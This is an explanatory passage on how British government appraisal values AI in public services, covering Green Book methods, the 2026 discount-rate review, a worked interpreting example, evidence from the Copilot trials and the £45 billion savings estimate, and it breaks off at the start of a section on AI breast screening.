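# The social value of AI in public services, and how governments account for it

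## Value without a market price, and how governments count it

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) in many of the services they run. Hospitals use it to help read scans, schools to tutor pupils, councils to route buses, and welfare offices to decide whom to pay or investigate. Some of these uses save money, which shows up in a budget, but most of the value they add does not. Patients, pupils and benefit claimants pay little or nothing when they use a public service, so there is no price from which to work out what it is worth to them.

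Economists call such a gain non-market value, meaning a benefit that no one pays for in a market. Officials still have to decide whether to buy the software and weigh its opportunity cost, the best other use of the same money, which might be nurses' wages. To do so they use appraisal, an estimate of a proposal's costs and benefits made before anyone commits money. In Britain the manual for appraisal is *The Green Book* (2026), published by HM Treasury, the finance ministry. Government departments must follow it when they plan significant spending.

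### Why a service can be worth more than anyone pays for it

A woman who speaks Tigrinya and very little English goes to her doctor with chest pain, and the doctor calls a phone line where a human or machine interprets for them. The woman pays nothing. The health service pays the operator a market price per minute, but that price only measures what the line costs. The line's value to the woman is what she would have given up to describe the pain in her own words, which may be much more.

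Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up for a benefit, which economists infer from behaviour or survey answers. In a shop, part of this amount is recorded as revenue. Someone who would have paid £5 for a coffee and gets it for £3 receives £2 of value that no accounts record. When a service is free, none of the value to the user is recorded as revenue.

People who never use the phone interpreting service also benefit from it. If it helps a doctor learn that a patient's cough has lasted two months, and the doctor tests for tuberculosis, the patient's neighbours are safer. A twelve-year-old daughter who would have come along to interpret doesn't have to miss school. Economists call such effects on third parties externalities, and they are a standard reason for governments to provide services that the market would undersupply.

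Option value is what people gain from being able to use a service if they come to need it. The economist Burton Weisbrod argued in 1964 that a national park's entrance fees might never cover its costs, even though many people who had not visited would pay something to keep the chance of visiting. A retired bus driver from Gujarat who speaks good English may value having the interpreting line available, since people with dementia can lose a second language before their first. Existence value is what people gain from knowing that something exists, even if they never expect to use it. John Krutilla, writing on wilderness in 1967, pointed out that people value places they have no intention of ever seeing. Similarly, a person with no use for the line may care about living in a country where everyone can explain their symptoms in words.

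Cultural value is harder to attribute to any single user. A phone line that handles Welsh or Sylheti lets people conduct serious business in those languages, and languages no longer used for it tend to lose their young speakers. Much of the benefit goes to people not yet born, and no caller would think of paying for it.

Rights are also hard to include in a sum of benefits, because a patient's claim to treatment does not depend on what she would pay for it, and many people hold that rights limit which trade-offs a government may make at all. The United Nations' 1966 covenant on economic, social and cultural rights recognises rights to education and to the highest attainable standard of health. Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people with characteristics such as disability or race, and HM Treasury lists this among the legal duties that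 every appraisal must reflect.

These kinds of value overlap, so adding them together can count some benefits twice. If a survey asks the woman what the line is worth to her, her answer may already reflect her daughter's missed lessons. Adding a separate sum for the lessons would then count them twice.

### What AI changes

A human interpreter costs about as much for the thousandth call as for the first. Most of the cost of interpreting software is early or fixed (the contract, the safety testing, the link to the patient record), and each extra call costs pennies. Staff therefore start to use it when nobody would have booked an interpreter, such as for a question at the pharmacy counter at eight in the evening. The gain from these calls may be large, because people would otherwise have struggled to understand each other. When the software replaces a human interpreter who was doing the job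 well, the gain is the fee saved minus the harm from the software's errors. A total of calls handled doesn't separate these two kinds of call. It also counts the most trivial call the same as one about chest pain, and staff make more trivial calls when each one costs little.

Much of the rest depends on staff. One doctor opens the line whenever a patient struggles, while another still brings the nephew into the room because that is quicker, even though both surgeries have the same product at the same price. A trial in a couple of keen surgeries is therefore a poor guide to what two hundred ordinary ones will gain from the product.

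Unlike a hospital scanner, the tool also changes after purchase. A supplier can replace the language model behind the line overnight, and the line may get better at Tigrinya and worse at Sylheti. An appraisal made in March may be out of date by November. One response is to pay for flexibility. Where uncertainty is high or a decision is hard to reverse, HM Treasury recommends real options analysis, which puts a value on being able to change course as information arrives. If the line's quality might rise or fall sharply within a year, a one-year contract with an easy exit could be better value than a cheaper five-year one. HM Treasury also tells officials who appraise a short IT contract to count the cost of moving to another system when the contract ends.

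### Appraisal, step by step

Officials begin with an objective, which HM Treasury asks them to state as an outcome where possible. An objective such as "fewer patients leave the surgery without understanding their treatment" could be met by an AI interpreting line, but also by more human interpreters, translated letters or a better booking system. If the objective were "install an AI interpreting line", officials would have nothing to compare the line with. The Treasury then asks for a long list of ways to meet the objective, which officials cut to a shortlist of about five. The shortlist always includes business as usual. It should normally also include a "do minimum" option, which does no more than meet the objective, so that decision makers can see whether the extras in more ambitious options are worth their cost.

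Governments measure the benefit of an AI system against the counterfactual, officially called business as usual, which is what would have happened without the system. Outcomes that would have happened anyway are deadweight, and only the remainder, the additionality, counts in the proposal's favour. With AI, it is easy to overlook that business as usual also changes. Doctors and receptionists already have translation apps on their own phones, and the apps get better every year whether or not the health service buys anything. HM Treasury warns that officials who exaggerate the costs and risks of carrying on as before will make government action look better than it is.

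Next comes pricing. The scope is everyone who lives in the United Kingdom, so the daughter's schooling counts alongside the surgery's time. Where a market price exists, officials start from it. Elsewhere they can use:

- generic prices, which come out of agreed research, such as the official value for a tonne of carbon emissions;
- revealed preference, which infers willingness to pay from what people do, for example from the bus fares and lost hours that patients spend to reach a doctor who speaks their language;
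- stated preference, which means asking people in a survey what they would pay;
- wellbeing valuation, which uses statistical links between people's circumstances and how satisfied they say they are with life, and prices a one-point change on a ten-point scale for one person for one year.

HM Treasury considers survey answers often biased or inconsistent, and wants them used only where there is no robust evidence from behaviour. But the value of a quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), one of the most important prices in the system, is based on surveys. A QALY is one year of life in full health, and is the unit in which health gains are counted. Willingness to pay also rises with income, which is one reason officials sometimes give extra weight to gains for poorer households.

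If officials cannot put a defensible price on a benefit, they should at least quantify it, for example by giving the number of consultations held in private. If they cannot quantify it, they should describe it in words. HM Treasury's main example of a benefit that cannot be priced is national security. Defence proposals therefore usually go through cost-effectiveness analysis, in which officials price only the costs and compare what each option delivers for its cost.

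Benefits that arrive later count for less. Officials first strip out general inflation. For each year t they then take benefits (B) minus costs (C) and divide by (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate, and they add up the years:

NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)^t, from year 0 to the last year

The result is the net present value, which HM Treasury calls the net present social value because B and C cover the whole of society. At a discount rate of 3.5%, a £1,000 benefit five years from now is worth £842 today. The benefit-cost ratio is the discounted benefits divided by the discounted costs, so a ratio above one means that the priced benefits exceed the costs.

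The benefit-cost ratio is less robust than net present value because it depends on how analysts classify savings. If the AI line cuts the bill for human interpreters, an analyst can add that saving to the benefits or subtract it from the costs. The choice changes the ratio but not the net present value.

Before presenting the figures, officials must correct for optimism bias, the habit of underestimating costs and overestimating benefits, by adjusting both according to how wrong similar forecasts have been. They must also list any effects they could not value in money alongside the figures, so that the decision-maker can consider them.

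### The discount rate after the 2026 review

The February 2026 edition of the Green Book set the discount rate, r, at 3.5% for the first thirty years and lower after that, with a separate rate of 1.5% for effects on life and health. The 3.5% came from the Ramsey rule, r = δ + μg + L, where δ is impatience (0.5%), g is the expected yearly growth in consumption per person (2%), μ measures how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as people get richer (1), and L allows for catastrophe (1%). The reasoning behind the growth term is that a pound will matter less to our grandchildren if they are richer than we are.

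HM Treasury commissioned an independent review of the discount rate in December 2025, partly out of concern that 3.5% undervalued projects with distant payoffs. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, found that the growth figure, g, was out of date because it described 1949 to 1999. They lowered g to 1.5%, raised μ to 1.25 and added a new term of −0.5% for rare economic disasters, reasoning that savings are especially valuable to a society that might become poorer. That gives 0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.875%. They treated this result as approximate and settled on 2% after comparing it with yields on inflation-proof government bonds, a survey and practice abroad. They then added 1% for the risk that a project's benefits rise and fall with the economy, bringing the total to 3%.

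The government adopted the 3% headline rate. University of York (2026), Freeman's employer, reported that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five more in part. It said they also promised to revisit the rate every five years. The change is dated 28 October 2026 in the update log of HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), a web page that has carried each edition since 2013.

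Freeman and Groom also advised ending the separate 1.5% discount rate for health. Officials would instead convert health gains into money, increase that value by about 2% a year, and discount it like everything else. The reviewers expected this to leave present values roughly unchanged. The effects on decisions about medicines were still under discussion a month later. In *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a November 2026 roundtable from York Health Economics Consortium, the consultant Hayden Holmes said the basis for NICE's own rate was unclear. NICE advises which treatments the health service should fund.

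The cut in the discount rate matters more for a railway or a hospital building, which officials appraise over sixty years, than for software, whose contracts rarely run beyond five or ten years. In today's terms, it raises the value of £1,000 of benefit in year 30 from £356 to £412, and the value of the same benefit in year 4 from £871 to £888.

### A worked example with invented numbers

All figures in this example are invented. A regional health service wants patients with little English to understand their treatment, and has shortlisted two proposals besides business as usual. One is AI translation of letters and text messages, and the other is a live AI interpreting line for the consulting room. Both run for five years, with set-up in year 0. The priced benefit is staff time saved through fewer missed and repeated appointments. Officials have already corrected the figures for optimism.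 For brevity, they are shown as differences from business as usual, although HM Treasury prefers business as usual to be set out in full.

| Option (invented figures) | Cost in year 0 | Cost per year, years 1–4 | Priced benefit per year, years 1–4 | Net present value at 3% | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated letters and texts | £200,000 | £100,000 | £200,000 | +£171,710 | 1.30 |
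| Live interpreting line | £1,000,000 | £400,000 | £600,000 | −£256,580 | 0.90 |

The interpreting line brings in £200,000 a year more than it costs to run. Over four years, discounted at 3%, that comes to £743,420, which is less than the £1 million spent at the start. Counting only priced benefits, the letters are a much better investment.

The unpriced benefit, which letters do not provide, is that patients in 30,000 consultations a year can speak to the doctor in private instead of relying on a relative or on gestures. Some of them have things to say that they could not say with a husband in the room.

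Appraisers who have no price for privacy can calculate its switching value, which is how much it would have to be worth to change the decision. Thirty thousand consultations a year, discounted over the four years, come to about 111,500. The line's shortfall is £256,580, so it breaks even if privacy is worth £2.30 per consultation. To beat the letters, it has to make up £428,290, or £3.84 per consultation.

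The choice depends on whether a private and intelligible conversation with a doctor is worth at least £3.84. If the health service already pays £12 a time for human interpreters in consultations it judges serious, that suggests the answer is yes, at least for similarly serious consultations. An official could then reasonably recommend the option with a ratio of 0.90 over the one with 1.30.

The recommendation is fragile, though, because it depends on how often doctors use the line. If they use it in half as many consultations as planned, the priced benefit halves to £300,000 a year while the contract costs the same, and the net present value falls to minus £1,371,710. Each private consultation would then have to be worth £27.68 for the line to beat the letters, well above the £12. The discount rate matters much less. At the old 3.5%, the line's net present value would have been about £9,000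 lower.

Some of the effects without a market price are harms. Translation software will mistranslate some things, probably more often in languages with little training data, and it may displace interpreters whom frightened patients would have preferred. An appraiser who counts privacy as a benefit but omits these harms biases the comparison in the software's favour.

### What the 2026 Green Book says about ratios below one

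For years, an official would have struggled to defend the interpreting line with a benefit-cost ratio of 0.90. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026) explains that the government opened a review in January 2025, after regional leaders had long complained that the appraisal system held back investment outside London and the south-east of England. The review found that decision makers still relied too heavily on benefit-cost ratios. That would tend to count against regions with lower wages and land values, where the same improvement produces a smaller priced benefit. Similarly, an AI drafting tool for commercial lawyers will show more priced benefit per hour saved than an AI interpreting line for cleaners.

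The February 2026 edition defines value for money as a balanced judgement about the best use of public resources to meet a proposal's objectives. The judgement covers priced and unpriced costs and benefits, the effect on public finances, the spread of gains and losses between groups and places, and the risks. Officials may not reject a proposal because its benefit-cost ratio falls below a threshold such as two, and a proposal with a ratio below one can still be value for money if its unpriced benefits are significant. HM Treasury also rules out comparing ratios between proposals with different objectives, so officials may not reject the interpreting line because a bypass scored 2.5.

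This leaves more room for judgement, but also for advocacy, since anyone can list "dignity" as an unpriced benefit. HM Treasury has two safeguards. Proposals with relatively low ratios must face rigorous scrutiny, and officials should calculate how much an unpriced benefit would have to be worth for the proposal to break even, then use past evidence to judge whether that value is likely. The second rule, which the £2.30 calculation applies, is the more important safeguard because it gives sceptics a specific number to dispute. The government has also begun to publish business cases for major projects, so outsiders can check them.

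It is not yet clear whether decisions have changed. In June 2026 HM Treasury cited shorter guidance and new summary tables, and it expected the new approach to shape choices such as Northern Powerhouse Rail, a planned set of rail links across the north of England. It also admitted that departments had not yet absorbed the approach well enough to keep using it without central enforcement.

### Public value as an alternative

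Some scholars think it is a mistake to start from money values, however much room the method gives to effects without a price. Their alternative is public value, which is what citizens collectively gain from a public body's work, including fairness and trust as well as outcomes. The term causes some confusion because HM Treasury mentions "public value" as another name for its concept of social value.

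Mark Moore, a scholar of public management at Harvard, set out the idea in *Creating Public Value* (1995), a book for managers. He argued that a public manager's job is like a company executive's, except that the manager creates value for the public. The manager has to align a worthwhile purpose, support from the politicians and citizens who authorise the work, and the capacity to carry it out. For the interpreting line, this raises questions that the table above leaves out: whether patients accept a machine in the room, whether a local politician will defend it after the first serious mistranslation, and whether the surgeries can run it when the network fails.

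Barry Bozeman's *Public Values and Public Interest* (2007) defines public values as a society's broad agreement on the rights and benefits citizens should have, the obligations they owe in return, and the principles on which government should rest. A public value failure occurs when neither the market nor the state provides what those values require, which can happen even where the market is efficient. A market in human kidneys might match buyers and sellers efficiently and still fail by this standard, as might an interpreting service that works well in twenty profitable languages but doesn't cover the other eighty.

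Mariana Mazzucato and Rainer Kattel, economists at University College London, object to the assumption that governments only step in to repair markets. With Josh Ryan-Collins, in *Challenge-Driven Innovation Policy* (2020), they argued that public bodies also create and shape markets, and that cost-benefit analysis suits small changes better than large ones because it compares options while holding the rest of the economy fixed. A government that pays for good speech recognition in minority languages may make possible services that nobody has thought of yet, and an appraisal of one phone line would miss them. HM Treasury accepts part of this argument, and tells officials that when a group of projects aims at transformational change, dividing the total value among the individual projects makes little sense.

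Public value is a weak guide when a manager has to choose between two options on one budget. Suppose the interpreting line is stronger on equal treatment, and the letters have firmer political support and fewer technical risks. Under Moore's scheme, the manager should care about all of these, but the scheme gives no rate of exchange between them. HM Treasury recommends against simply weighting and scoring each option on each value and adding up the scores, which it regards as lacking an objective basis. It does accept a stricter version for complex technical trade-offs at the long-list stage, in which experts and stakeholders, with a trained facilitator, judge how much a swing from worst to best on one criterion matters compared with a swing on another. These judgements also set an exchange rate, in points instead of pounds.

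Public value is therefore more useful early and late in the process than in the middle. It helps officials notice what an AI system might affect before they decide what to measure, and afterwards it helps citizens object that a service was efficient but unfair. In between, it does not help a finance director choose which of several proposals to drop.

### The other official meaning of "social value"

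In appraisal, social value is the total gain in people's welfare from a proposal, minus its costs to society. British procurement officials use the term for something much narrower. Their usage grew out of a 2012 act that required public bodies to consider wider local benefits when buying services. The Cabinet Office's *Procurement Policy Note 026 The Social Value Model* (August 2026) defines social value in central government contracts by how a supplier will provide "good British jobs, skills and opportunities in every postcode".

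PPN 026 replaces a model that the Cabinet Office had made mandatory only in October 2025, under which buyers chose from a longer list of outcomes. According to Stotles' supplier guide, *PPN 026 explained* (2026), the new model has two outcomes, good jobs and skills, and applies to contracts worth £1 million or more that departments begin to tender from 1 January 2027. Social value must carry at least 10% of the marks for contracts between £1 million and £5 million, and at least 20% above that. Totis Kotsonis, a procurement lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons (2026), thought the change could help growth but warned departments to word their tenders carefully to avoid breaching Britain's international trade commitments.

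The two meanings of social value can conflict, as they do over jobs. In appraisal, HM Treasury tells officials to assume full displacement, meaning that whoever takes a job created by the proposal leaves another job to do so. New jobs therefore normally add nothing to a proposal's estimated social value. In procurement, jobs make up most of what counts as social value. If central government bought the hypothetical interpreting line, which costs £2.6 million over its life, a bidder could earn a tenth of the marks or more by promising apprenticeships, even if they did nothing to improve the interpreting. A minister who praises the social value of an AI contract may therefore mean the apprenticeships rather than any benefit to patients.

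## Time saved by AI assistants in British government offices

Staff time is the easiest of AI's benefits to price, because governments already pay for it. If software writes up a meeting and saves an official half an hour, the value of that time can be calculated from her salary. It is much harder to find out whether anyone outside the office benefits.

Twenty thousand civil servants in twelve British public bodies had licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot from 30 September to 31 December 2024. Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It drafts and summarises text, writes up meetings and searches the files its user has permission to open. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, which would add up to 13 working days a year.

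### How the trial arrived at 26 minutes

The 26-minute figure is an average of respondents' own estimates rather than measured time. It comes from a survey near the end of the trial, which 7,115 people answered. They estimated how much time Copilot saved them on an average day by picking a band, from "none or less than 5 minutes" up to "more than an hour". Analysts assigned each answer the midpoint of its band, or 60 minutes for the top band, and averaged the results.

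The survey had no band for people whom Copilot had slowed down, so lost time could not lower the average. Counting every saving above an hour as exactly an hour biased the average downward. Respondents also seem to have used Copilot more than non-respondents. Only 2% of respondents had never used it, whereas Microsoft's usage records showed that about a fifth of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If everyone who skipped the survey had saved nothing, the average across all 20,000 licences would have been about nine minutes. The true average is surely higher than that, but probably lower than 26 minutes.

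The Government Digital Service used no comparison group. It acknowledged that the savings were self-reported and that it could not tell what people did with the time. In *AI efficiencies* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter to the civil service's chief operating officer, the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, asked how officials had calculated the "curiously specific" 26 minutes and how they had accounted for licences, training, maintenance and cyber security.

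Asking similar questions of people without the software helps in estimating the time saved. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2026) surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and a comparison group in a trial involving 3,549 staff. It analysed the results with econometric methods, which can adjust for known differences between the groups but cannot correct for people misjudging how long their own work takes.

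Some widely repeated figures rest on much weaker evidence. Microsoft and the government spent a year quoting a saving of 43 minutes a day for health service staff, and the figure helped to justify a Copilot deal worth about £120 million for 505,000 staff. Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?*, an article on a trade site, reported that a freedom of information request had shown the figure came from 86 self-selected case studies. The report containing them came from a firm that sells Copilot installations.

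### What one department found when it looked harder

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the twelve bodies, gave about 70% of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of staff. As it explained in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), it then asked everyone to keep a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long it would have taken without it. The response rate was 32%, and the 300 usable diaries covered 1,424 tasks.

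The diary also asked whether people had used what Copilot produced, and whether they would have done the task at all without it. For an ordinary task, the saving was the time without Copilot minus the time with it. If someone threw the output away, or did the task only because Copilot was there, analysts counted the time spent as a loss. This rule is a little harsh, because half an hour spent on an illustration for a briefing that would otherwise have had none counts as half an hour lost, even if the illustration makes the briefing clearer.

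Data analysis fell from 2 hours saved per task to 0.6 after the correction, and generating images went from 1.5 hours saved to half an hour lost. Drafting documents held up well, at 1.3 hours instead of 1.5. Scheduling meetings cost people an extra 0.6 hours a time, although the cross-government survey had credited it with a saving of nine minutes. (Only 14 diary entries concerned scheduling, so nobody should lean on that one.)

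According to Microsoft's usage records, licence holders in the department averaged 1.14 Copilot actions per working day. At that rate, saving 26 minutes a day would require each action to save about 23 minutes, which is believable for writing up a long meeting but not for a short email. The department warned that its findings are not comparable with those of other departments, and its staff may have used Copilot less than others did, but the 26-minute figure is still hard to reconcile with so few actions.

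Eleven people carried out set tasks, six with Copilot and five without, while a researcher watched and timed them. A second analyst marked the results blind on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 07:30 | 07:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Data analysis in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
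| PowerPoint slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |

Each figure comes from only two or three people, so differences in skill alone could explain any of these gaps. AI tools have also improved a great deal since these sessions in early 2025, so the spreadsheet scores are a poor guide to what an official would get today. But the slides illustrate a problem with surveys that ask only about time saved. People with Copilot finished nearly eight minutes sooner and got much more wrong. Such a survey would record the time saved but not the errors.

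Critics most like to quote this evaluation's statement that it found no "robust evidence" of higher productivity. That is weaker than a finding that productivity did not rise. Productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation, which collected little data on it. The evaluators interviewed six colleagues of Copilot users, who had noticed no improvement, but that is a very small sample.

The evaluation also found benefits that are hard to measure in minutes saved. A user with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder told interviewers that Copilot had "levelled the playing field". A colleague with a hearing disability could take a sip of water in a meeting without fear of missing something, because there would be a record afterwards. Neurodiverse staff were more likely than others to recommend the tool, though this was one positive result among several dozen comparisons and could be due to chance.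 If the difference is real, it reflects a benefit that has no market price, and a calculation based on salaries would miss it.

### From minutes to money

Saving 26 minutes a day over 220 working days comes to 95 hours a year. The UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026), guidance for departments on making the case for digital spending, values 20 million working days at £3.1 billion. That is £155 a day, or about £21 an hour for a 7.4-hour day. At that rate, the time each user saves is worth about £2,000 a year, and the time 20,000 users save is worth about £40 million a year.

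The public gains £40 million only if the reported time savings are real, staff put the time to use, and the new use is worth at least as much as their pay. If half of the reported time is real and staff reuse half of that for something worth their salary, the £2,000 would be worth £500.

Whether AI assistants really save time depends partly on how much checking their output needs. In the Department for Business and Trade, 22% of diary keepers had caught Copilot presenting false information as fact, and for 30% of slide decks people spent longer on quality assurance than they would have without Copilot. If an official skips the check, someone else may later have to spend time correcting the error.

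Saved time is hard to reuse because it comes in short intervals. A caseworker who needs 40 uninterrupted minutes to decide a claim can't do much with nine minutes before lunch and six after. Some staff in the Department for Business and Trade reported spending more time on policy and strategy, while others went to training sessions or took a lunchtime walk. The walk counts in an appraisal because civil servants' welfare also counts, but its value depends on what it is worth to the walker, not on her hourly pay.

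Even time that staff put back into work may not help the people they already serve. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI and data, examined transcription tools in social work and found that freed time may go into larger caseloads. If a social worker who no longer types up her visits takes on three more families, those families gain because they would otherwise have waited. Her existing families may get no more of her attention than before, and if she used to think about their cases while typing, they may get less. A department that counts hours saved will report the same figure whether she spends them on existing families, new ones or neither.

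### What official statistics can see

National statistics should show whether the time saved improves services. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) measures the productivity of public services by dividing their output by their inputs. It measures output by counting activities, such as operations or pupils taught, and weighting each by its cost, so a hip replacement counts for more than a blood test.

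If the Office for National Statistics (ONS) only counted treatments, a hospital could raise its measured output by rushing patients. After the economist Tony Atkinson reviewed the methods in 2005, the ONS began to multiply its counts of public services by an index of quality where it had the data. For health, the index draws on measures such as survival rates, waiting times and patient surveys. For education, it relies mainly on exam results.

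In a hypothetical example, a service handles 4% more cases after buying an AI assistant, quality falls by 1%, and the licences raise its inputs by 2%. Quality-adjusted output is 1.04 × 0.99 = 1.030, and productivity is 1.030 / 1.02 = 1.009, a gain of 0.9%. Without the quality adjustment, the gain would appear to be 2%.

The method is least useful for offices like those in the Copilot trial. Where statisticians cannot count a service's output, the ONS has traditionally assumed that output rises and falls with spending on inputs. Defence is the standard example, and the UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician’s Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025) described how hard it is to define output for a ministry whose purpose is "to protect the nation and help it prosper". The output of policy work is similarly hard to define. Under this assumption,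 measured productivity never changes, so the national figures would not show the gain if a policy official learned to write a better briefing in half the time.

Most departments can't fill the gap with their own records of what each service costs and delivers. The Public Accounts Committee (2025) concluded that departments have neither the obligation nor the incentive to collect cost data in enough detail. Council staff interviewed in 2026 could not prove a return on their AI tools. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has found that governments in general measure the effects of AI poorly.

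### Cashable savings

Finance ministries care a great deal about whether they can take back the money saved. The UK government's *Government efficiencies and savings (2022/23)* (2025) defines a saving as cashable, or cash-releasing, if it directly reduces a department's budget, all other things being equal. Better quality and avoided spending can be valuable without being cashable.

Small time savings are hard to turn into budget savings. If each person saves 26 minutes a day, it takes 17 people to free up the equivalent of one full-time post. If all 17 do the same job in the same office, their manager can leave the next vacancy unfilled and share out the work. If they are lawyers, economists and press officers spread across several buildings, no post disappears and the pay bill stays the same, but the government still has to pay for the licences.

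The £2,000 can therefore be an accurate value for staff time and still not belong in a spending plan. This distinction matters most for the largest figure in the debate.

### How the £45 billion was built

In January 2025 the UK government's *State of digital government review* estimated the savings and productivity benefits of fully digitising public services at over £45 billion a year, or 4–7% of public spending. In a press release, the government said this was more than enough to pay for every primary school in the country for a year, which made the estimate sound like cash it could spend.

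*Electronic Government* (2025), a written answer by the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology to a question in the House of Lords, attributes £36 billion of the total to automating routine tasks, £4 billion to moving services online and £6 billion to reducing fraud. (These add up to £46 billion, which differs from the total, presumably because of rounding.) Officials had analysed the civil service and scaled the results up to the whole public sector.

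The £36 billion therefore makes up most of the estimate. Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work* described the estimates behind it, which journalists at Politico had obtained through freedom of information requests. Officials had judged what share of each civil service grade's work was routine, and put it at 62% for the most junior grade. Verdict, a technology news site, pointed out that the government had not assessed whether existing AI could automate those routine tasks.

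The Copilot trial can't provide the missing evidence, because only 14 of its 7,115 survey responses came from administrative assistants, the grade for which the estimate assumed the most automation.

A later note from the minister for AI, Feryal Clark, put the £36 billion at the cautious end of a range that reached £72 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target?* The savings had no target date, and officials still had to work out what the necessary projects would cost. Laura Gilbert, formerly the government's head of AI, told MPs that the method was "perfectly good" but also "a guess". She expected some easy early gains, then many projects that would each take a year and a half to save 1%, using skilled people who could have been doing something else. The £45 billion does not include this opportunity cost.

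In their written answer, ministers said that a "sizable proportion" of the total would be cashable, but not how much. The June 2025 Spending Review left the total out. When an MP asked why, Darren Jones, then Chief Secretary to the Treasury, replied in HM Treasury's *Public Sector* (2025) that it was a long-term estimate of potential benefits. For comparison, the IFS, a research institute that studies the public finances, counted almost £14 billion of planned efficiency gains in public services by 2028–29, £9 billion of it from the health service.

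MPs were blunter by the summer of 2026. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) named hype as one of four barriers to digital reform, and gave the unsupported £45 billion figure as its example. This seems a fair criticism of how ministers used the number. The figure is less objectionable as a rough measure of how much the state spends on work that someone might one day simplify, but it should not be compared with the cost of primary schools.

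### How departments should now count the benefits

The government's framework of April 2026 applies to individual projects. To estimate time saved, a department identifies the jobs that a tool will affect, the tasks within them and the hours that staff now spend on those tasks, then multiplies the expected time saving by average salaries. If a chatbot allows a call centre to close, the department can count the posts removed instead.

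The framework also gives a new national estimate of what AI could be worth to the civil service, £6.3 billion a year. To produce it, analysts had a large language model read 200,000 civil service job descriptions and score about 1.5 million tasks for how far current AI could assist with or automate them. Only £1.1 billion of the total was potential cost reductions. The other £5.2 billion was productivity, meaning time that staff could spend on something else. The framework equates this with 5.2 million working hours, which must be a mistake, since it implies that an hour of a civil servant's time is worth £1,000. At £21 an hour, the figure would be about 250 million hours.

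The same document states that staff in the Copilot trial "saved an average of 26 minutes per day" and converts this into a full year of work for 1,130 people. The conversion applies the survey average to all 20,000 licence holders, including those who never opened the program. The passage does not mention that the savings were self-reported.

Departments should also value what users gain. If AI checks passport photos faster, the benefit is the number of days saved multiplied by the daily value of having a passport. If a service stays open at night, the benefit is the cost users avoid by not rearranging their day, which may take a survey to estimate. For fewer mistakes, departments multiply the errors avoided by the cost of reprocessing each one, and separately by the harm to the person affected. The framework sensibly warns that automation may increase wrong decisions. Setting these values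 is harder than multiplying them, and the department has to decide what a day with a passport is worth to someone whose mother is ill abroad, compared with someone planning a holiday.

In a worked example of the savings from cheaper channels, a service handles 100,000 transactions a year, each costing 25p online, £4 by phone and £8 by post. If 10,000 phone users and 10,000 postal users move online, the service saves £3.75 per phone user and £7.75 per postal user, or £115,000 in total.

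This probably overstates what a department would save in the early years. The cost per transaction includes items such as software licences and the digital team's salaries, which do not fall when one more person stops phoning. The remaining callers may also have harder problems, so each call takes longer. The framework assumes that at most 90% of people will use online services, since about a tenth of adults do not use the internet. Closing the phone line to get the full saving would take a service away from those people.

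To correct for optimism bias, officials without better data start by cutting a digital project's benefits by 54% and adding 200% to its costs. They may reduce both adjustments as they show that they have managed the risks. For Copilot, the 54% cut lowers the £2,000 saving to about £920. The health service's deal works out at about £238 per person, which triples to £713 if the cost adjustment is applied in full and the whole cost is charged to a single year. The software still pays for itself, before counting training and support, if staff put at least 77% of the remaining saved time to good use.

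### When minutes are good evidence

By that calculation, without the adjustments, a £238 licence would cover its cost if it saved its user about three minutes a day and the user spent them well. The purchase could therefore be worthwhile even if the survey's estimate of 26 minutes is much too high.

Better evidence than surveys also shows that the tools can save time on some tasks. In one study cited by the government's framework, people who wrote business documents with ChatGPT took 17 minutes on average, compared with 27 for those without it, and their documents were better. In another, customer support agents with an AI tool handled 14% more inquiries per hour, and the least skilled among them handled 34% more. Measuring the minutes saved also lets managers compare offices that do very different work. If drafting saves an hour in both a tax office and a Welsh policy team, and scheduling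 saves nothing, managers in both know to start with drafting.

Saving time matters most where there are too few staff and a queue, as with the radiologists who read breast scans. It can help officials clear a backlog of benefit claims and give people the decisions they are waiting for, while in a policy team it may lead to longer documents. Citizens Advice Scotland, an advice charity, reported that an AI system had cut waits from 24 hours to under a minute and annual costs from £500,000 to under £30,000, and that advisers had moved from the contact centre to the front line. The charity was describing its own project, but an outsider can check waits and budgets.

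A department with a backlog could test its assistant the same way. It could give the software to a randomly chosen half of its benefit offices six months before the rest, and compare how long claimants waited and how many decisions were overturned on appeal.

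## AI reading of breast-screening images

Swedish researchers used AI in screening a random half of a large group of women and recorded what happened to both halves. Nobody tested Copilot this way. Health also has an official unit and an official price, unlike better briefings, so economists can go further in calculating the value of AI here than in most public services.

The NHS invites women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every three years from the age of 50 until they turn 71. Two specialists read each set of images separately, and a third looks if they disagree. They still miss some cancers. A cancer found after a clear result but before the next invitation is called an interval cancer. Interval cancers are typically more aggressive than those found at screening, and their number is one of the main measures of how well a programme works.

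### The Swedish trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers on the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to either ordinary double reading or reading with AI.

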